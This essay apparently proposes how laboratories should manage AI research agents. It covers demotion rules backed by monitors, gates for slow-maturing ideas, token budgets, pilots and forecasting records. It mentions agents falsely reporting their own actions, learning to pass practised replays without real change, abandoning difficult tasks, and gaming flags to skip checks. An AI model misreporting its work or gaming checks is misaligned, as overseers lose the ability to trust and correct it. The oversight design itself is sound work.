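Extending an agent's autonomy should be slow and require a person's approval, while withdrawing it should be fast and automatic. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 21,600 actions over a 60-hour weekend, so a laboratory can't wait until Monday to withdraw a permission. The rules below are an untested proposal.

| Trigger | Immediate response | New level | What restores the old level |
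|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags an action | Pause the agent | Unchanged | A person confirms a false alarm |
| More minor breaches than the target rate allows | Withdraw the permission concerned | One lower, for that permission | A fix, then 300 clean runs |
| A serious breach, or a false report about the agent's own actions | Pause every copy and cancel its credentials | Level 1 | A known cause, a fix, clean replays, then clean runs at each level in turn |
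| A new model, new tools or new instructions | Withhold the highest permissions | One lower | Clean trials of the new version |

One serious breach should be enough for demotion, meaning one that affects people outside the laboratory or weakens its controls, such as publishing data or changing a log. Minor breaches, such as starting a fifth helper when the limit is four, should lead to demotion only when they exceed a set rate. If the target is one minor breach per 1,000 runs and an agent completes 3,000 runs a week, an agent that just meets the target will commit about three a week. Demoting it every time would keep it permanently at the lowest level of autonomy. It would commit eight or more by chance in only about 1% of weeks, so eight in a week would be a reasonable trigger.

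The technology for acting quickly exists. Raj reports that Anthropic passes every action on its most-used internal platform through a monitor before the action takes effect, usually within seconds. Human attention is scarcer. The monitor blocked about 690 actions a day in August, and reviewing each for ten minutes would occupy 14 people full-time. A blocked action alone therefore shouldn't lead to a demotion that only a person can reverse.

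Anthropic has a second system that analyses activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. A laboratory where people review so few cases should also have them read a random sample of the rest.

Demoting an agent doesn't have to waste its compute. If the agent loses its right to manage the week-long optimizer run, a person can take over and let the training job continue, provided the job isn't part of the breach. This makes it easier to demote an agent promptly, because nobody has to weigh the breach against losing $129,000 of work.

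A demotion has to cover every copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and tools. Otherwise an agent could lose its permissions in one session while an identical copy kept them in the next. After a serious breach, someone outside the project should decide when to restore permissions. In OpenAI's system, the user examines a paused session and decides whether it continues. That works for false alarms, but a user with a deadline has a reason to dismiss a real breach as a false alarm.

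Replaying the incident is a sensible first test of a fix, but one clean replay is weak evidence that the fix worked. OpenAI notes that its model doesn't necessarily repeat a bad action in a replay, partly because of chance. An unfixed agent that repeats the breach one time in five would pass a single replay 80% of the time, and it would take 14 replays to bring its chance of passing all of them below 5%. The laboratory should also keep some incidents out of training, because an agent can learn to pass the replays it has practised on without becoming more obedient elsewhere.

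Strict demotion rules can make an agent too timid. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that keeping a model within its scope trades off against avoiding "laziness", where it gives up on a task that becomes difficult. A laboratory can reduce this problem by never counting a request for permission as a breach, even if it refuses the request. After each fix, it should also give the agent difficult tasks that can be finished within its permissions and count how many the agent abandons.

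## When results come slowly

A laboratory can also lose good ideas by judging them too soon. Sometimes the outcome that matters can't be measured until later. A change to pretraining might make a model easier to fine-tune, but nobody can tell until fine-tuning starts two months later. Sometimes an idea looks poor at first, like an optimizer that performs worse than another for most of a training run but better near the end. And sometimes the agent runs out of budget while it is still making progress.

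Late outcomes and token shortages need different remedies, because more tokens won't make an outcome arrive sooner, and a quick substitute measurement won't help an agent that ran out of tokens halfway through its work.

### Five late improvers in the funnel

The earlier funnel of 1,000 bets treated all 20 good ideas alike. Suppose five of them improve late. After 10 GPU-hours they look much like bad ideas, so they pass gate one only 20% of the time, while the other 15 still pass 80% of the time. By gate two the late improvers have caught up and pass as often as the other good ideas.

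| Bets | Start | Pass gate one | Pass gate two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, improve early | 15 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Good, improve late | 5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Bad | 980 | 98 | 4.9 |

Only one of the five late improvers passes gate one. The laboratory finds about 11 good ideas instead of 13.6, and each takes about 5,800 GPU-hours instead of 5,130.

The laboratory would struggle to notice the loss. Ideas that improve late make up a quarter of its good ideas but only one in 13 of its successes, so a researcher who reviewed those successes would conclude that good ideas nearly always show promise early.

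Loosening gate one to catch late improvers would take much more compute. If scores follow bell curves, as before, a threshold low enough to pass four of the five late improvers would also pass about 66% of the bad ideas. The laboratory would find about 16 good ideas, but its total compute would rise from 64,100 GPU-hours to about 239,000, or about 35,000 GPU-hours for each extra good idea.

### Rankings that change during training

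How often ideas improve late depends on the kind of research. Early results can be particularly misleading for optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the ranking of two optimizers could flip late in a run, sometimes more than once. Training programs usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and some optimizers gain more from this decay than others. Muon was the best when models trained on modest amounts of data, but Kron and Soap overtook it in longer runs, at eight times the standard amount of data.

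A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also a poor substitute for a finished short run. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the run's planned length. Halfway through a week-long run the rate is still high, whereas a run planned for three and a half days would have finished lowering it by then. Comparing the two at a gate will therefore underrate the longer run.

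A laboratory can get a fairer reading by copying the model partway through training, lowering the learning rate on the copy and scoring it, while the original run continues unchanged. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with a model of 8 billion parameters, using copies that finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. It reports that scores rose rapidly each time once the learning rate began to fall.

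An early score may rank ideas wrongly if the outcome that matters comes later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models trained with learning rate decay to models trained at a constant rate. The constant-rate models scored lower than the best decayed models before fine-tuning but higher after it. A gate that used the earlier score would have rejected the better schedule.

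The pattern in early results sometimes predicts which option will finish best, even when the early ranking doesn't. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, studied warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak. At high peak rates, a longer warmup made a model worse at first and better later. They wrote a formula with one term for the early harm and another for the lasting benefit, fitted it to results from the first 32,000 training steps, and used it to choose a warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, runs with the chosen warmup ended with a loss (the model's prediction error) only 0.0016 above that of the best warmup tested, compared with 0.0126 when warmup was always 10% of the run.

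As few as three short runs can be enough to fit the formula. But this works because warmup has a known trade-off that someone could write down, and a new research idea usually doesn't have one.

There is also evidence that late improvers can be rare. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tuned the settings of small neural networks by training 200 candidates for a single pass through the data, then training only the best three to the end. This often lost little in final performance, and more elaborate stopping rules added little or nothing. The rule would have failed if slow starters had often ended up performing best. All the candidates were variations on a simple, well-understood kind of network, so the result is reassuring for routine tuning but is much weaker evidence about new optimizers.

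### Agents that stop their own experiments

Even if a gate allows time for slow results, an agent may end its experiment before any result reaches the gate. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a project planned for five days and later extended to six. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* explains that each agent tried its boldest hypothesis first, on small or artificial data, and moved to something safer when the result was weak, so the agents ended up with their least interesting ideas.

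One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that no such approach would work.

Kirgis and colleagues had expected something like this from their pilots. To prevent it, they barred the agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours unless a helper agent judged the exploration sufficient, but the rule didn't solve the problem.

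A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed differently. The agent used up its $3,000 token budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another and began a larger test of its best candidate only when little remained. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the results much, since the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data.

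Other agents have misjudged how long training takes. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found four cases where an agent ended a training run after claiming it had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it had. The agents had mistaken total processor time, summed across many processors, for elapsed time. Another agent stopped a run after three passes through the data because it had "plateaued", then switched to a method that started out worse and let that one continue. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), an agent stopped a training run that needed about ten hours, although it knew it had about 21 hours left.

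These are individual failures, and some of the models are old, but a laboratory can easily guard against them. Before a long run, the agent could register the earliest point when the result will be meaningful. The launcher would then reject requests to stop the run before that point unless the run had crashed or its loss had become infinite. It could also show the agent the true elapsed time.

To prevent GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, the laboratory could release the token budget in parts. Of $3,000, it might release $1,000 for exploration and reserve $1,500 for a proper test of the best candidate and $500 for analysis and writing. The agent's helpers shouldn't be able to waive these limits.

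### Tasks that need more tokens

An agent can also fail because its token budget is too small. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran recent models on the same tasks with different token limits. Models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

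Low token limits affect long tasks most. The number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a laboratory limited every project to 2.5 million tokens, it would stop all projects of that length, however good the agent was, and would probably conclude that agents can't do them.

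The remedy depends on whether the agent was still improving when its tokens ran out. If its verified score rose during the last third of the run, the lab should repeat the stage with a larger budget. If the score had been flat for hours, as in most of the ResearchGym runs, more tokens probably won't help much.

More tokens also help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but lists this as an open question. It seems likely for slow research. An agent waiting six weeks for a fine-tuning result gains little by rereading its own plan and would do better to pause. A paused agent uses almost no resources, so the laboratory can put the project on hold, save its files and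 give the GPUs to another project.

### Surrogate measures and accelerated approval

Waiting does have a cost if the next stage depends on the result, and a surrogate measure can shorten the wait. Whether it is worth using depends on how much better it is than guessing. Suppose 2% of bets are good, and a surrogate passes 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The share of good bets among those that pass is

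0.02 × 0.6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 3.9%.

Screening with the surrogate doubles the odds that a promoted project is good, but 96% of promoted projects are still bad. The screening also stops 40% of the good projects.

Adding more surrogates of this quality doesn't help much. Even if their errors were unrelated, a bet would have to pass six of them before it was more likely to be good than bad, and fewer than 5% of the good bets would pass all six. A surrogate this weak is better used to decide which bets run first than to stop any of them.

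Drug regulators have used surrogates for decades. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before anyone knows whether the drugs help patients live longer or feel better. The company must show an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial. The programme began during the AIDS crisis, and HIV drugs are its clearest success. The amount of virus in a patient's blood changes within weeks and turned out to predict illness and death well.

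Other surrogates were less reliable. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the FDA revoked that approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 because fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit for mothers or babies, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

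The drug Makena shows how long a provisional decision can last when a new decision is needed to end it. Companies have little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial that could lead to their drug being taken off the market, so a 2022 law lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before it grants provisional approval.

### Provisional promotion

A laboratory can promote a bet provisionally on the same principle, but with stricter terms. When the bet passes a surrogate test, the laboratory sets aside compute for the slow test and starts it as soon as possible. The promotion expires on a fixed date unless the slow result has arrived and supports the bet. The risk of losing its budget gives the agent an incentive to finish the test.

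The slow results also show how good the surrogate is. If 20% of the bets it promotes are supposed to be good, compared with 2% without it, about 20 finished tests would usually be enough to tell whether it works. For the weak surrogate above, which raises the share only from 2% to 4%, the laboratory would need nearly 500, and a surrogate that hard to distinguish from picking bets at random isn't worth using as a gate.

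Slow tests of promoted bets can reveal false passes, but only a few randomly promoted failures can reveal false stops.

The danger is that a laboratory can commit too much compute before the first correction. If agents receive 100 provisional promotions a week at 200 GPU-hours each, and the slow test takes six weeks, the laboratory will have committed 120,000 GPU-hours before the first result arrives. It should cap the number of unconfirmed promotions, perhaps at 50 for a new surrogate, and raise the cap once the surrogate has a track record.

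### Several schedules at once

Provisional promotion helps only ideas that look good on some early measure. An idea that looks poor on all of them needs a longer first test, but the laboratory doesn't know how much longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by trying several lengths. It extends successive halving and was designed for hyperparameter tuning. In its main example, candidates train for at most 81 passes through the data, and each cut keeps about a third of them.

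| Schedule | Candidates at the start | Passes before the first cut | Number of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 81 | 0 |

The five schedules use similar amounts of compute. The first finds the best candidate quickly if good candidates show promise early, and the fifth gives every candidate a full run. Li and colleagues proved that Hyperband needs only modestly more compute than the best single schedule, without anyone having to know in advance which one that is.

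In image recognition experiments, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, which trains every candidate fully. But repeating only the most aggressive schedule did even better on two of the three datasets, where the protection offered by the more patient schedules turned out to be unnecessary.

Hyperband protects slow research bets less than it seems to. In this example it starts 128 candidates, and only the five in the fifth schedule are safe from early cuts, so a particular late improver has about a 4% chance of being protected. This hardly matters in tuning, where many different settings may be nearly as good as the best one. But if only five research bets in 1,000 are good late improvers, the five protected places will usually contain none of them. A laboratory that copies Hyperband should choose which bets go into the fifth schedule instead of filling it at random.

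### Patience as an incentive

Another reason for funders of human research to be patient is that patience changes what researchers attempt. Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) found that the best way to encourage new methods is to tolerate or even reward early failure and pay for long-term success. The National Academies' committee cited Manso's work in its review of ARPA-E.

An invented example shows why. A researcher has two years, with one attempt in each, and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being excellent, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. The new method therefore has only a 42% chance of success in the first year. But the researcher can keep it if it succeeds and return to the familiar method if it fails, which raises the chance of success in the second year to 62%. Over both years, trying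 the new method produces 1.04 successes on average, compared with 1.00 for the familiar method. This advantage disappears if the researcher would lose their funding after one bad year, because they could not return to the familiar method.

Tolerance for early failure needs to be combined with rewards for later success, because a researcher with guaranteed funding might do nothing. In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso (*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2011) found that people explored more when they lost nothing for early failure and were paid well for later success than when they received ordinary performance pay or a fixed wage.

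The best-known evidence from working scientists compares two American funders of biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for about three years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds a person for five years and usually renews at least once. Its first review is lenient and its second is stricter. A scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of money to wind down or find another funder.

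Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI scientists with similar NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimate that HHMI's support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that HHMI scientists took bigger risks. Better funding for the same research would explain this pattern less easily.

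But HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, and its money and prestige could explain part of the difference. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite.

### Which of these remedies suit agents

Much of the argument for patient funding depends on scientists' fear of losing their grants. A scientist whose grant ends may have to close a laboratory and dismiss its staff, so the threat of an early review changes which projects they propose. Agents have no staff or career to lose, and those in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues gave up early even though nobody had threatened to cut their funding and they had most of their token budgets left. Promising them more patience would probably have changed little.

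Training could produce the same caution in an agent without fear. Suppose developers reward an agent each time one of its bets passes gate one. In the funnel, a good idea would earn the reward 80% of the time if it improves early, but only 20% of the time if it improves late. After enough training, the agent would stop proposing ideas that improve late. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the final verified result and leaving unfinished bets out of the training data instead of counting them as failures. The agent then learns more slowly, because each reward has to wait for the slowest test to finish.

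HHMI's combination of a lenient first review and a strict second one also makes sense for agents, but for a different reason. The laboratory should be lenient at the first test in the funnel, because that is where late improvers are misjudged. The second review still has to be strict, because an agent will keep using compute as long as it is free.

Surrogates, provisional promotion and Hyperband don't depend on motives, so they carry over directly to AI agents. Some are easier to apply to agents, because a laboratory can pause an agent for six weeks without paying it, or give the same idea to several copies on different schedules.

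### How much compute to reserve

A reserve for slow bets would let a few of them skip gate one and go straight to stage two. It would be separate from any reserve for research that has no measurable result, because slow bets must still show one at gate two. How much the laboratory gains from the reserve depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which bets will improve late.

Suppose agents flag 50 of the 1,000 bets as likely to improve late, and all 50 skip gate one. The table shows how much extra compute each extra good idea would take, compared with sending the same 50 bets through the ordinary funnel.

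| Bets in the reserve | Extra good ideas found | Extra GPU-hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of the 50 are good late improvers | 2.7 | 6,800 |
| 2 of the 50 are | 1.4 | 11,800 |
| 1 of the 50 is | 0.7 | 21,700 |
| The 50 are chosen at random from all bets | 0.3 | 46,700 |

The rest of the funnel uses about 5,800 GPU-hours per good idea, and the reserve is nearly as efficient when the flags are good. It is eight times worse if the choices are random, and the only reason to run it then would be to test the gate.

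An agent that flags a bet should therefore have to say, before the first run, when the result should improve and why. For example, it might say, "The new optimizer gains most during decay, so it should overtake the baseline in the last fifth of training." The laboratory can check that claim later, but it couldn't check a claim like "This idea needs more time." Each agent should also get only a few flags, since otherwise it could flag everything and avoid gate one.

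No experiment has established the right size for such a reserve. In the Hyperband example, the schedule without cuts takes just under a quarter of the compute, but that example concerns tuning, where the schedule was sometimes unnecessary. How well early rankings agree with final ones is a better guide. *Don't Waste Your Time* (2024), a study of early stopping, cites evidence that Hyperband's advantage over random search shrinks as this agreement weakens. A laboratory whose early tests predict final results poorly should have a larger reserve, and one that mostly tunes settings may need hardly any.

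Reserving ten percent of compute for slow bets is a reasonable place to start. In the funnel, that is about 7,000 GPU-hours a round, enough for 16 to 21 bets. If the agents' flags are as good as in the first row of the table, the reserve should produce about 11 good ideas over ten rounds. If only one flagged bet in 50 is good, it should produce three or four. That difference is large enough for the laboratory to tell whether the flags work. If they do, it could raise the reserve toward a quarter of its compute. If they don't, it could cut the reserve to the few percent needed for checking the gate.

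## When everything depends on one expensive run

A reserve gives a slow idea a longer test, but it can't help an idea that has no useful test below full size. In machine learning, some methods beat their alternatives in small models but lose to them in large ones, or the reverse. No earlier milestone can justify the expensive run for such a method, because only the run itself can show whether the method works at full size.

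Some results from small models probably won't hold for large ones. A method may fix a weakness that large models don't have, so its advantage disappears with size. Another method may need an ability that small models lack. For example, reinforcement learning on hard problems works only if the model sometimes finds a right answer. If a small model succeeds once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing any success to learn from. A large model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would produce about 100 successes, so a method that looked useless in the small experiment could work well in the large one.

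People who make this argument often cite a remark attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. The remark supports the argument less than it seems to, because it is about whether to use a large cluster to run one big experiment fast or many in parallel, not about whether small experiments give wrong answers. It is also old, since the same passage describes combining hundreds of GPUs as a recent achievement. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.

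### How well small models rank the options

The best direct test of the objection concerns training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It then measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two mixtures would be better at the largest size. Results from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute needed at the largest size.

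If scores follow bell curves, 80% agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. This makes it a much better test than those considered for the funnel, which had correlations of 0.5 and 0.6. A laboratory that chose the apparent best of the 25 mixtures would get, on average, about 80% of the improvement that the true best would give.

Small models fail most coding problems, so counting their correct answers ranked the mixtures little better than chance. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, they correctly predicted the better mixture in about 80% of pairs on two coding tests. The change didn't help on two mathematics tests. A small run can therefore appear uninformative because its score is too crude.

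They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extending it to the largest. None made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the mixtures at one size. This is surprising, because the fitted trends crossed often, and a ranking at one size can't be used to predict when one mixture will overtake another. But chance moved scores by up to 2 percentage points even at the largest size, which makes real crossings hard to distinguish from noise.

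This evidence is encouraging for choices among ordinary data mixtures, but the largest model was tiny by current standards, and none of the options was a new kind of model.

### Gains that grow with size

The benefits of larger changes in method depend more on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

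The larger of the two changes was the move from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At 2023 compute levels, the two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 88% figure is a very long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters.

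The Transformer was already far ahead in the small models, so an early gate would have promoted it and only underestimated the gain. It therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small experiments to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and they recommended too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022. The two recommendations were about equally efficient within the range Kaplan's team had tested. The difference in efficiency appeared only in larger runs, so more experiments of the original size would not have exposed the mistake.

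A simple model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can happen. Write A for the quality of an algorithm, T for training compute and C for the resulting capability. In an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T.

Two algorithms with qualities of 10 and 100 both give 25 at T = 5, so no number of repeats there will show which is better. At T = 50, the first gives 500 and the second gives 2,500.

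Researchers disagree about how common such methods are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results and found that changes in how fast performance improves with scale had contributed little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this, though they found that most newer refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size they tried. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up and so looked for them.

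The historical record can't settle the question, because it mostly covers methods that did well enough at small scale for someone to try them at large scale.

### Predicting the loss but not the abilities

Laboratories have forecast some results of large runs very well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

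But knowing a model's loss doesn't let anyone predict what the model will be able to do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. Pachocki said it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels, and he doesn't know which will appear next.

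Loss also doesn't reflect improvements from later training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

The objection is therefore strongest when a run is meant to produce a new ability, and weak when it is meant to reach a lower loss with a familiar method. A research agent that requests a decisive run should have to state which of these purposes the run serves.

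### What a pilot is worth

Even an imperfect small run can be worth paying for. Suppose a decisive run costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of producing a result worth $200 million. Without a pilot, the average gain is

0.3 × 200 − 50 = $10 million.

Now add a pilot that costs $5 million and passes 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. The laboratory does the full run only after a pass, so its average gain is

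0.3 × 0.9 × 150 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 50 − 5 = $28.5 million.

| Pilot | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $10 million |
| $5 million, accurate | 90% | 20% | $28.5 million |
| $15 million, more accurate | 95% | 10% | $24.3 million |
| $5 million, weak, laboratory follows it | 60% | 50% | $4.5 million |
| $5 million, weak, laboratory ignores it | 60% | 50% | $5 million |
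| Free and perfect | 100% | 0% | $45 million |

The weak pilot wastes $5 million because its result can't change the laboratory's decision. A $50 million run that might pay $200 million is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 25%. Passing the pilot raises the chance from 30% to 34%, and failing it lowers the chance to 25.5%, so the laboratory should go ahead either way.

Before paying for a pilot, a laboratory should therefore write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing whatever the result, it should skip the pilot. In the table, a perfect pilot raises the gain by $35 million, so a laboratory should never pay more than that for any pilot.

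A pilot can also make an idea worth trying when it would otherwise be too risky. If the idea has a 20% chance of success, the full run loses $10 million on average, and the laboratory should refuse it. Running the accurate pilot first turns that loss into an average gain of $14 million.

### A ladder of forecasts

For methods whose benefit depends on model size, the milestone should be a correct forecast rather than the usual one of beating the baseline. Suppose an agent believes that its optimizer hurts small models and helps large ones. It runs the optimizer at several scales, each with ten times the compute of the last, and registers the expected saving before each run.

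| Run | Share of the full compute | Cost | Registered saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rung | 0.1% | $50,000 | −3% |
| Second rung | 1% | $500,000 | −1% |
| Third rung | 10% | $5 million | +1% |
| Decisive run | 100% | $50 million | +3% |

An ordinary gate would stop this optimizer at the first rung. On the ladder, it passes if the result is close to the forecast, for example within 2 points. An optimizer that scored −3% on every rung would fail at the third, because it wasn't improving with size as the agent had claimed. The three rungs cost $5.55 million in total, or 11% of the full run, and the laboratory can stop after any of them.

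Extending a trend magnifies errors. If chance moves each measured saving by about 1 point and the true trend is a straight line, the projection for the full run has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A projected saving of 3% would then be about two standard errors above zero. Running the first two rungs four times each instead of once would cost another $1.65 million and reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points. But extra runs at those sizes can't show whether the trend stays straight, so the laboratory still needs the third rung.

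If the laboratory saved money by replacing the third rung with a smaller one at the bottom, the error would rise to 2.2 points. This magnified noise may be why the fitted curves in DataDecide did no better than simple rankings. Fitting a curve is worth the extra noise mainly when there is reason to expect the ranking to change.

A series of smaller runs cannot rule out a sudden change in the trend between the largest of them and the full run. Testing the parts most likely to fail can reduce some of that risk. For example, an optimizer might become unstable only in a very wide model. To check for this, the laboratory can build the full-sized model and train it for 0.5% of the planned steps, which would cost about $250,000. This would reveal a memory problem or an early instability, but not an instability that develops after a month.

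The idea also has to work with the rest of the training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from several improvements and expected a combined gain of 21.7 times, but they measured a gain of 7.9 times. A decisive run usually combines many recent ideas, so the third rung should test the complete recipe with and without the new optimizer.

### Milestones inside the run

Unlike a pilot, a decisive run produces its early results from a model of the right size. Its first fifth can therefore provide a milestone even if no smaller run can.

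The laboratory could instead skip the pilot and check the $50 million run partway through. After spending $10 million, it would compare the run's loss with the baseline's loss at the same step. If this check stops 60% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones, the average gain rises from $10 million to about $24 million. Adding the accurate pilot raises it only to about $30 million, assuming the errors of the two tests are unrelated. A laboratory with a reliable check inside the run may therefore not need a pilot.

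DataDecide gives this approach some support. Its partly trained models ranked the data mixtures as well as fully trained smaller models that had used the same compute. However, all its models followed the same kind of learning-rate schedule, and a ranking can change when the learning rate falls, as it did with the optimizers discussed earlier.

The laboratory should set the stopping rule before the run begins. Suppose the run costs $50 million and success would be worth $200 million. After spending $10 million, the laboratory should continue if the chance of success is at least 20%. When only $10 million remains to be spent, a 5% chance is enough. A rule such as "stop if the loss is outside the forecast range at three checks in a row" should therefore use a wider range toward the end.

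People also need permission to stop the run. A team that has worked toward it for a year will find reasons to continue, and an agent trained on finished projects may do the same. When the stopping rule is met, the run should stop by default, and anyone who wants to continue should have to justify it to someone outside the team.

### Getting something from a failure

A failed run can still teach the laboratory something. If that knowledge is worth $20 million, the average gain from the original run, with no pilot or early stop, rises from $10 million to $24 million. The break-even chance of success falls from 25% to about 17%.

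If a run combines five untested ideas and does badly, nobody can tell which one caused the problem, and finding out could take five more runs. The team should settle every choice it can in smaller runs and use the full-scale run only for the question that needs it. It should also save copies of the model throughout. If a new optimizer fails in the last month, the team can return to an earlier copy and finish with the old optimizer, which both locates the fault and produces a usable model.

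OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The expensive pretraining would then still be useful even though the final model failed.

Before the run, the agent should write down what the laboratory would conclude from a success, a failure and an unclear result. If it can't name a conclusion for the failure, the run needs redesigning.

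### The return of prior justification

The small-bet allowance waived justification because a $50 review can't pay for itself on a $3 experiment, but almost any competent review can on a $50 million run. If reviewers refuse 60% of bad ideas and 10% of good ones, as in the earlier example, they would raise the average gain from $10 million to $26.5 million. Even the cost of a month of their time would hardly reduce that gain.

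Real reviewers may be much worse than that at judging whether an unfinished idea will work. In the study by Si and colleagues, scores given before the work was done were almost unrelated to scores given afterwards. If a reviewer's judgment were as uninformative as the weak pilot, the right decision would be the same with or without it. The review should therefore focus on what a person can check: the results from the ladder, the tests of weak parts, the stopping rule, and whether a cheaper experiment could answer the question.

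An agent that has learned to choose good experiments but can't explain its choices can still meet most of these demands. It can predict the saving on each rung, when in training the gain will appear, and what result would prove it wrong, all without saying why its optimizer works. A second agent can look for reasons to refuse the run, and a person can judge whether the tests address those reasons.

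The other part of the agent's case is its forecasting record. Suppose it gave each of 40 medium-sized experiments about a 65% chance of success, and 26 succeeded. Its true success rate on experiments like these is probably between 50% and 78%, well above the 25% required for the decisive run.

An agent's record on medium-sized experiments may not hold for a decisive, full-scale run. The agent can't build a record at full scale, because a laboratory that does two such runs a year would need five years to collect ten results. Even with ten, the laboratory would fail to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one about 15% of the time. It should look instead at how the agent's record changes with scale. If the agent's 65% forecasts came true 65% of the time for $50,000 experiments but only 50% of the time for $5 million ones, the laboratory could reasonably assume a rate below 50% at $50 million.

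An agent could also improve its record by making many easy forecasts. The laboratory can prevent this by counting only forecasts that differed from the forecasts of a fresh model given the same information. A record of being right when the fresh model was wrong is good evidence of judgment, even if nobody can put that judgment into words.

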